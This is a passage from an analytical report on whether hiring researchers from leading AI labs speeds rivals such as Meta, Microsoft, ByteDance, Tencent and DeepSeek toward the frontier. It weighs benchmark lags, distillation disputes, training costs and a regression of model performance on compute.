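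Meta's ranking has since slipped. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the larger Muse Wonder a score of 44, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leading model 65. Google's best model scored at least 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Muse Wonder ranks fifth at best, counting only each developer's best model. A second version, Muse Wonder Full, led all models on one of the index's nine tests, which involves working with PDF documents.

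Part of the fall is due to competition, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new generations of models in the autumn. The tests also changed, as Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in late October with 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. Meta might have lost ground for that reason, but SpaceXAI and most developers of open-weight models also lost ground.

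### How much of the gain came from the hires

The jump from 18 to 52 overstates what the new team added. Maverick answered immediately, whereas Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and reasoning raises scores on this index substantially. With the same weights, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, a difference of 23 points, although that is on version 5 of the index, not the version used for Meta's models. Much of Meta's 34-point gain could have come from adopting reasoning, which OpenAI had demonstrated in September 2024 and DeepSeek had described in a paper in January 2025.

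Bansal and other recruits from OpenAI presumably helped Meta adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. It is notoriously unstable, as Meta acknowledges, and people who have kept such runs stable before are probably useful. But the basic method was public well before the recruits arrived, and by 2026 many companies without them had good reasoning models.

This problem doesn't affect Meta's efficiency claim because it concerns pretraining, the stage before a model learns to reason. Meta said its new methods could match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". (Meta describes "thought compression", a penalty on long reasoning, as a separate technique, although The Next Web attributes the saving to it.) The two models came out a year apart. On average, better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, so a tenfold saving would take about 27 months. A year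 of average progress would cut the compute by a factor of about 2.8, which leaves a factor of at least $10/2.8 \approx 3.5$ to explain.

The hires could account for some of that factor of 3.5, but the number is uncertain. Meta estimated it by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models rather than training two large ones, and outsiders cannot check it. The eight-month trend may not hold for 2025. Maverick was also a poor starting point, and a company with outdated methods can make rapid progress by copying published work. Chinese developers had published a lot by mid-2025. The new team may have contributed new ideas, secrets remembered from their old labs, or just the judgement to choose the right papers. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's architecture, training data or methods, so outsiders can't trace any of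 them to a particular lab.

Meta's other inputs also grew. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 it expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as gigawatt-scale. More chips do not directly explain a model that needs less compute, but they let researchers run more of the experiments they use to find better methods.

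Meta also bought a stake in a data supplier and worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare medical training data. In March 2026 it created a unit to build what an internal memo called a data engine. Some engineers drafted into the unit found the data collection mind-numbing, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). None of this required anyone from OpenAI, though experienced recruits may have known which data to ask for.

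The effect of new management is harder to separate from the effect of the hires, because Wang was one of them. He came from a data company and had never trained a frontier model, so whatever he added was mostly authority, money and urgency. A new boss with the same budget might have got much more out of the old staff, but there is no way to know, because Meta changed its leadership and its researchers within weeks of each other.

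Other developers' results provide a rough check on how much Meta's hiring mattered. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, shows models from Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi scoring between 53 and 57, all above the first Muse Spark. These Chinese companies had no hiring campaign like Meta's, although a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, leads Xiaomi's model team. They reached Muse Spark's level at most two months after Meta, probably with far fewer chips. By August, even Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the revised index (Willison, 2026), about nine points more than the first Muse Spark.

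The comparison with SpaceXAI further weakens the case for crediting Meta's rise to its recruits. SpaceXAI had lost almost all its founders by March 2026, while Meta had spent the previous year hiring. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists both among four companies that came within ten points of the leader in June and July, with the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z AI. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 then scored 61 in August, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September. The two companies achieved nearly the same result after opposite changes in senior staff, but both had a great deal of computing power.

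The hires' share of Meta's gain can't be calculated, because too many other things changed at the company at the same time. They probably contributed something, since Meta already had enough chips in early 2025 for a training run larger than GPT-4's and still failed. But other companies soon reached 52 without such a team, so the hires more likely saved Meta some months than several years. This reasoning applies less well to Meta's September score of 62, which no Chinese developer had matched, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come within three points of the leader in July. By September Meta also had much more hardware than any Chinese developer.

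### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 people at Inflection, a startup that had built a chatbot called Pi. They included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who became head of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan, also formerly of DeepMind, who became the division's chief scientist. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use Inflection's models, so the team could keep using its earlier work. Britain's competition regulator later decided that hiring nearly all the staff, with their know-how, amounted to acquiring part of a business, but it cleared the deal.

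The Inflection team that moved to Microsoft had been close to the frontier. Less than two weeks before the move, Inflection announced a model that averaged more than 94% of GPT-4's performance in the company's own tests, and said it had used 40% as much training compute. Observers might have expected the same people, with access to Microsoft's data centres, to produce a competitive model within a year.

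Microsoft began public testing of MAI-1-preview in August 2025, 17 months after the team joined. It was the first large language model that the division had trained entirely in-house, using about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models. Models from six other developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, ranked higher, which left the team further behind the frontier than when it joined.

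Microsoft's new team may have fallen short for reasons other than a lack of skill. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's models and had little commercial need for a second-best model of its own, and Suleyman's division also ran consumer products such as Copilot. According to Suleyman, the contract with OpenAI had also limited how large a model Microsoft could train until the two companies renegotiated it in October 2025. Microsoft had plenty of chips, but its team could not use them as freely as Meta's team could use its own. The case is weak evidence about what experts can carry with them, but it does show that a capable and mostly intact group can spend a year and a half at one of the world's richest companies without producing a frontier model.

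### ByteDance and Tencent

Moves from American labs to Chinese companies matter more for policy because the US government might want to prevent them. The dates of two such moves by senior researchers are reasonably clear.

Yonghui Wu joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI department, Seed. He had spent about 17 years at Google, where he was first author of an influential 2016 paper on machine translation and later worked on Gemini. ByteDance was already a serious AI developer. In January 2025, shortly before news of his arrival, it released Doubao 1.5 Pro, which it said matched GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had first released eight months earlier. In April it published a reasoning model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5, that scored 87% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American schools, compared with 80% for DeepSeek's R1.

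Wu had been there for only about two months by then, so the team must have done most of that work without him. A fairer test is Seed 2.0, which ByteDance released in February 2026. In the company's own tests, it roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out two or three months earlier. Taken at face value, these results mean that ByteDance's lag shrank from about eight months to about three during Wu's first year. But ByteDance was also spending about 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) on infrastructure in 2025, had been hiring heavily within China, and was improving quickly before he came. One research leader among many hundreds of staff could have made an important difference that outsiders could not distinguish from these trends.

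Shunyu Yao worked on agents at OpenAI before moving to Tencent. He was first author of the paper on ReAct, a widely used method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. According to press reports, he moved in September 2025. Tencent confirmed the move in December, when it made him chief AI scientist, responsible for its language models and their infrastructure. Another researcher named Shunyu Yao moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025.

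Tencent had released its Hunyuan 2.0 model earlier that month, and in April 2026 it previewed Hy3, which it described as its strongest model so far and the first trained on its rebuilt infrastructure. None of the top 14 models in MEO Advisors' June copy of the index came from Tencent. None came from ByteDance either, but the copy omits some models, including Muse Spark. Tencent had one of China's largest technology budgets and, by then, a senior researcher with recent experience at OpenAI, but it was still behind Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Z AI.

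### Time to results, and groups against individuals

| Company | Who moved | When | Next major model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Most of Inflection's staff | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | 17 months |
| ByteDance | Yonghui Wu | Early 2025 | Seed 2.0, February 2026 | About 12 months |
| Meta | More than 50 people from several labs | From June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |
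| Tencent | Shunyu Yao | September to December 2025 | Hy3 preview, April 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The times for ByteDance and Tencent are much less informative than those for Meta and Microsoft. ByteDance and Tencent had working teams that would have released new models anyway, so a short interval doesn't show that the newcomer worked fast. Meta and Microsoft were building new organisations, and even with money and chips they took between 10 and 17 months to show a first language model. xAI started from nothing and took 23 months to reach the frontier, compared with Meta's 10. That is roughly what one would expect if startups spend much of their time assembling hardware and building the company.

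Microsoft hired a team that had already worked together, yet it was slower than Meta, whose recruits were mostly strangers to one another. Economists' studies of other professions suggest that moving with colleagues usually helps, but other constraints seem to have mattered more at Microsoft. Meta did hire some existing groups. For example, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had worked together at Google DeepMind and left to set up OpenAI's Zurich office before moving together to Meta. Most of the other recruits had to form new working relationships, and several people left within weeks.

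The two Chinese companies hired individuals for their leadership, so neither case can show what a whole team's shared knowledge would have added. No Chinese company is known to have hired an intact pretraining team from a leading American lab.

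## DeepSeek and catching up without leading labs' alumni

The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to showing how far a team can get without veterans of the leading labs. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran, and staffed it mostly with recent graduates of Chinese universities. Few, if any, of its researchers had worked on a frontier model at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Twenty months after its founding, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

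### DeepSeek's models and their distance from the frontier

DeepSeek released its first language models in November 2023, about six months after its founding. Mistral took five months and xAI eight. This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's speed, because High-Flyer already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and employed engineers who knew how to run them. The largest early model, with 67 billion parameters, outperformed Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 but performed well below GPT-4.

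DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, so only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters were active at a time. Compression also shrank the model's working memory of earlier text by 93%. V2 was much better than the 67-billion-parameter model and cost 42.5% less to train. V3 followed in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was about level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

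OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported that it matched the December version of o1. Release dates can understate a lab's lead because labs test models before releasing them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI told US officials before the preview that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1's release, four months after the preview, was at the low end of that range.

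| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Roughly comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion (21 billion) | Somewhat below GPT-4 | More than 14 months |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | GPT-4o | 7 months |
| R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | o1 | 4 months from o1's preview, 1 from its full release |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | GPT-5 | 4 months |
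| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Disputed | 3 to 8 months |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion (8 to 16 billion) | Disputed | No estimate in months |

The lags for the first four models come from DeepSeek's own tests, so they are probably too short. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning slightly worse than that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro independently and put the lag at about eight months. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which DeepSeek thought it had already matched with V3.2.

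CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two with non-public tasks. It then borrowed a method from exam statistics. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4-Pro got 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by $3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time. But the gap varied a lot between tests. On a mathematics competition, V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

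This helps explain why published estimates disagree so much. In the same month that CAISI tested V4-Pro, Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports a similar figure from a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, who found that the gap on the LiveBench test fell from 15% early in the year to 3% after V4.1-Flash came out. When the leaders score above 80%, a few points can represent many months of work. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026) reports that early outside tests of the model pointed more to good value for money than to a lead in ability.

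The measured lag in months also depends on the method. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or eight points on its capability index. But it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, eight points would take almost seven months. New models raise the frontier in jumps, so an analyst has to decide whether to compare a trailing model with the next one above it, the next one below it or a smooth trend. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

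The current lag is probably near the upper end of recent estimates. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was within three points of the best American model on the Intelligence Index in late October 2026. A month later, on version 5 of the index and after another release from Anthropic, it was 19 points behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. Six to nine months seems a fair guess for the best Chinese models, and DeepSeek is probably in or near that range.

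### Who built the models

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five major papers. They used the institutions listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to reconstruct where these people had studied and worked. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

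| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (about 24%) | 80 (about 30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The 80 people with US affiliations are the main evidence against the idea that the team was purely home-grown. They are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that these researchers took home methods they had learned in the American research system.

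But experience at a US university is different from experience at a leading lab. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with US affiliations had spent just one year in the country. Their US institutions were mostly universities, from Stanford to Auburn. One author had a Google affiliation, but none is listed at OpenAI or Anthropic. A year in an American computer science department can teach someone how to do research and introduce them to useful people, but it would hardly teach them how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing, because universities don't have that many chips.

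Some of the US links may also be mistakes. The list includes a children's hospital, three drug companies and a charity for toddlers, and the study records Liang himself as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his known career has been in China. A catalogue that matches papers to people by name can easily confuse researchers with common Chinese names. OpenAlex could also miss someone who had worked on unpublished models at a secretive lab, because it lists a job only if the person published while holding it.

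A manual check supports the general picture. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* searched for biographies of R1's 18 core contributors and found where 12 had studied, in every case mainland China or Hong Kong. Five of them appear in Zegart and Johnston's study with US affiliations, which may have been short visits or errors. Liang said the V2 team was "all local", with no returnees from overseas. DeepSeek had some links to American companies, though. R1 contributor Daya Guo took a doctorate run jointly with Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and NBC Philadelphia reported that some staff had worked at Nvidia or Microsoft.

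DeepSeek's team had research experience, but not at a company that had already built a frontier model. The 31 people who co-wrote all five early papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card.

Other Chinese startups hired people with more experience than DeepSeek's staff. StepFun recruited from Microsoft Research Asia, and 01.AI's founding team had worked at Microsoft, Google Brain and ByteDance, according to KrASIA. Neither overtook DeepSeek, and 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025. But few of them had worked on frontier language models, and DeepSeek had a rich parent company, so the comparison shows only that a distinguished team was not enough.

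### How the know-how could have arrived

DeepSeek learned a great deal from published papers. The transformer, mixture-of-experts models and the scaling laws were all public before it existed, and its first large model closely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA. It was still using published work when it trained V4 with Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters that an American researcher had published and Moonshot had tested at scale. For V4, it also drew on research into on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's corrections to its own answers. Its cited sources included a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, the startup founded by OpenAI alumni. Some of the alumni's knowledge therefore reached DeepSeek without any of them joining the company.

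DeepSeek could compare its own models with open-weight models and test methods on them. In January 2025, for instance, it trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Anyone can inspect a released model's design, but they can learn much less from its weights about how the developers prepared the training data.

The preview of o1 also showed every competitor that reasoning models worked. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and published little about its training, but it disclosed that reinforcement learning produced the gains and that performance rose with more thinking time. That information is valuable to a team deciding how to use its chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect to that of the first four-minute mile, after which more runners seriously attempted one. Several labs released reasoning models within months, and other groups then tried to reproduce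 R1.

In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. They used it for R1 and were still using it for V4. They probably learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach was worth scaling up much further, but they already knew how to use it.

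They also learned by training a series of models, each major one larger than the last. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 without any irrecoverable jumps in prediction error and without going back to an earlier saved version of the model. Handling such jumps is one of the best examples of the tacit skill that veterans are supposed to bring, and this team seems to have acquired it through about 18 months of practice.

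For V4, DeepSeek built on a published idea but had to do its own research to make it work at scale. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed "hyper-connections", which widen the channel that carries information from one layer of a network to the next. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Its researchers solved this by restricting the matrix that mixes the channels to non-negative numbers, with every row and column adding up to one. Such a matrix cannot amplify a signal, so the signal does not grow out of control as it passes through the network.

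Theft is another possible route. In April 2026, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, described two cases in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). An intruder took technical information from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a jury convicted a Google employee in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Toner linked neither case to DeepSeek. She also said that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences and frequently move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs, but she gave no example involving DeepSeek.

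### The distillation dispute

American companies argue that DeepSeek took a shortcut by training on the outputs of their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this, and repeated the accusation in a letter to a House committee in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models to train competing ones.

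DeepSeek has answered part of this. Its researchers said in the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying V3 model contained some text written by OpenAI's models, as most recent web data does. None of the three companies is known to have published a detailed reply to Anthropic.

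Anthropic's figures suggest that DeepSeek was a minor user of Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it would have collected about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion it used to pretrain V4-Pro. But Anthropic could count only the accounts it detected, and a small amount of data can be valuable in the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens of text.

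DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show that distillation can be powerful. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 73% on a mathematics competition for American schools, compared with 80% for R1. On a test of graduate-level science, the scores were 62% and 72%. Smaller models trained the same way fell further short of R1. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company get close to a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but that it would still have to build its own reinforcement learning system.

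Toner considered the evidence of distillation strong but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. She pointed out that distillation is only one part of a larger training process, mostly as a source of data. She rated several other factors as at least as important, including the ability of Chinese researchers, whom she called genuinely innovative. She acknowledged that public information does not show how much distillation helps.

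Distillation passes on a model's abilities without its developers' know-how. A company that trains on Claude's answers gets a better model but does not learn how Anthropic built Claude. Distillation therefore substitutes for some of what a veteran of a leading lab could offer, and restrictions on where researchers may work would not affect it.

### What DeepSeek spent

Much of the excitement about DeepSeek in early 2025 came from a claim that it had built its latest model for less than $6 million. Fortune (2025) compared this with the reported cost of OpenAI's next model and put it at 3% to 5% of that amount. The number comes from the V3 paper, in which DeepSeek multiplied the length of its final training run by an assumed rental price:

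$$2.788 \text{ million chip-hours} \times \$2 \approx \$5.6 \text{ million}$$

DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and chip purchases. Further training to turn V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000 by the same kind of accounting, according to the *Nature* paper.

Estimates of total spending on hardware are roughly a hundred or more times higher. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute costs at close to half a billion dollars. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, including more than $500 million on AI chips. Outsiders can't check these numbers, and High-Flyer presumably used some of the hardware for trading.

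The final run was still efficient. By the same rule of thumb as before, V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, almost exactly what Reflection used for the first stage of Beam nearly two years later. Epoch AI estimates $4 \times 10^{24}$ for R1 and, much more speculatively, $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. V4-Pro's pretraining took about $10^{25}$, still only half the usual estimate for GPT-4.

The corrected figures matter because the lower original figures make it look as if DeepSeek acquired its know-how for almost nothing. DeepSeek learned by running experiments, which cost money because they use chips. A researcher who already knew which experiments would fail could have saved the company some of that money. Even with so much published, MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

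### Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu

Three other Chinese developers have come about as close to the frontier as DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek was just the one gifted team among many that failed. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. DeepSeek itself rated V4 level with Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on public agent benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen models were also in the leading Chinese group in the June 2026 ranking described earlier.

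Less is known about who built these models, because nobody has published a study like Zegart and Johnston's for the other companies. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and did research at Google and Meta before ChatGPT was released. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team for years, studied at Peking University. None of the three companies appears to have relied on a group of veterans from a leading American lab, but a few such hires could easily have gone unnoticed.

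These companies also share DeepSeek's weaknesses. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% in tests of hacking ability by the US and British governments in July 2026, while top American models averaged 76%. Four developers with different founders and staff are therefore at similar distances from the frontier. This suggests that shared conditions, such as public research, access to other companies' models and a shortage of advanced chips, matter more than who works for them.

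### How much the missing veterans could have cost

DeepSeek's record shows that a company can get close to the frontier without veterans of leading labs. Undetected hires or stolen secrets could weaken this conclusion, but there is no public evidence that either played a large part, and several other Chinese companies have done nearly as well.

The lag also gives a rough upper limit on how far a lack of veterans could be setting DeepSeek back. If it is six to nine months behind the leading American companies, and some of that is due to having far fewer chips, then the missing experience accounts for less than the full gap. An unusually talented team could be making up for a larger handicap, though. The same team would also probably have needed much longer without published research and OpenAI's demonstration that reasoning models worked.

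Veterans of leading labs might still have saved DeepSeek months of experiments or helped it use its limited chips better. DeepSeek also has not shown that a company can lead without them. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and most of the methods that help a follower, such as copying a published technique or training on a stronger model's answers, do not help a company already in front. DeepSeek has produced important ideas of its own, but it has not yet had enough chips to test whether they would take it into the lead.

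## Statistical estimates of what explains model performance

Most of the companies described so far gained money, chips and people at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the three. A regression over hundreds of models can hold compute constant and measure how much developers still differ. If one lab gets far more performance than another from the same compute, it has something the other lacks, and some of that might leave with its staff. Labs that get nearly the same performance have little private know-how for a departing researcher to take.

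Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this reasoning to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and calculated its training compute as six operations per parameter per token. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering.

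### The regression

Percentage scores flatten out near 100%, so Mertens and colleagues corrected them for guessing and converted them to log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 73% has 1 and a score of 88% has 2. They then estimated

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ is its training compute. Models are grouped into three release periods, and the period effect $\delta_t$ is an advantage shared by all models released in the same period. The developer effect $\nu_j$ is shared by all models from the same company. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the model. Ten major developers each have their own effect, measured relative to the average small developer.

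The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises log-odds by 0.79. That would take a model from 50% to about 69%.

The researchers divided up the variation in scores by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging how much each improved the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation, developer effects 14% and period effects about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%.

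Their best-known result, that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation that broke down the scores of the top-scoring models from the first and last periods. Compute's share was 77% for the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the second, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The difference between the two models is easier to interpret. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 log-odds higher, and its extra compute alone more than explains that improvement, contributing an estimated 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency for its size subtracted 1.3.

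Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first period and the last, or about 3.5 times more effective each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate, about threefold a year, from the falling price of running open models. But the regression shows no gain after mid-2024, which is hard to believe. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard, and the period effects may partly reflect changes in the kinds of model people submitted to it.

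### Turning an advantage into compute

Dividing a developer effect by 0.79 gives its value in tenfold steps of compute:

$$M = 10^{\,\nu_j/0.79}$$

An effect of 0.79 is therefore equivalent to ten times the compute. DeepSeek's effect is 0.28, which is equivalent to $10^{0.28/0.79} \approx 2.3$ times the compute. The table converts eight developers' effects in this way. Its ranges reflect the published standard errors but not any uncertainty in the 0.79.

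| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Equivalent compute, relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 times | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60 times | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13 times | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 times | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 9 times | 0.2 to 390 |
| Google | 0.63 | 6 times | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 5 times | 1 to 23 |
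| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 times | 0.6 to 8 |

Mertens and colleagues put the growth in compute between their two frontier models at nearly 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold steps. An advantage like OpenAI's equals one of these steps, and DeepSeek's equals about a third of one. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about 17 months of growth, and DeepSeek's equals about six.

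The study is least informative about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs whose know-how matters most here. Their ranges are so wide that the data can't distinguish them from small developers, because the three companies released few models in the period and outsiders have to guess how much compute most of those models took.

The estimates are much more precise for Nvidia and Microsoft, but neither had a frontier model of its own. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on text that larger models had generated. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs. The compute figures leave out the compute used for the larger models, so these developers look more efficient than they were. A researcher leaving Microsoft could take the Phi recipe, much of which Microsoft has published, but not the model that generated the training text.

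Models from the same company also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Among the major developers, after adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold. Errors in the compute figures must account for some of this spread, and some companies may have widened it by tuning certain models for the tests. Even so, a company's know-how evidently doesn't make all its models similarly efficient.

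### Problems with the frontier result

The 5,000-fold figure probably greatly exaggerates how much compute grew at the frontier. Llama 2 70B was not the best model of its time, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4 took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, about 24 times as many as Llama 2 70B. The figure for GPT-4.5, about $4 \times 10^{27}$, comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the site's estimates are very uncertain.

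Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the training would have taken between $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about 6 to 28 times as many as GPT-4's. A tenfold advantage in know-how is no longer small compared with that increase.

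Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found compute to be the main cause of progress at the frontier. In that version the last frontier model is DeepSeek's V3, which they list at $10^{25.8}$ operations. That matches the result of their formula when it counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower, or roughly four times Llama 2 70B's compute. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase would add about 0.5, but V3 scored 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B. Better methods and data would then explain most of the gain. The same error would make the estimate of DeepSeek's effect, 2.3-fold, too low, though a corrected regression might also have a different slope.

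The slope is not very stable. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, it is 0.47 instead of 0.79. At the lower slope, an advantage of 0.79 log-odds would be equivalent to using about 49 times the compute, rather than ten times.

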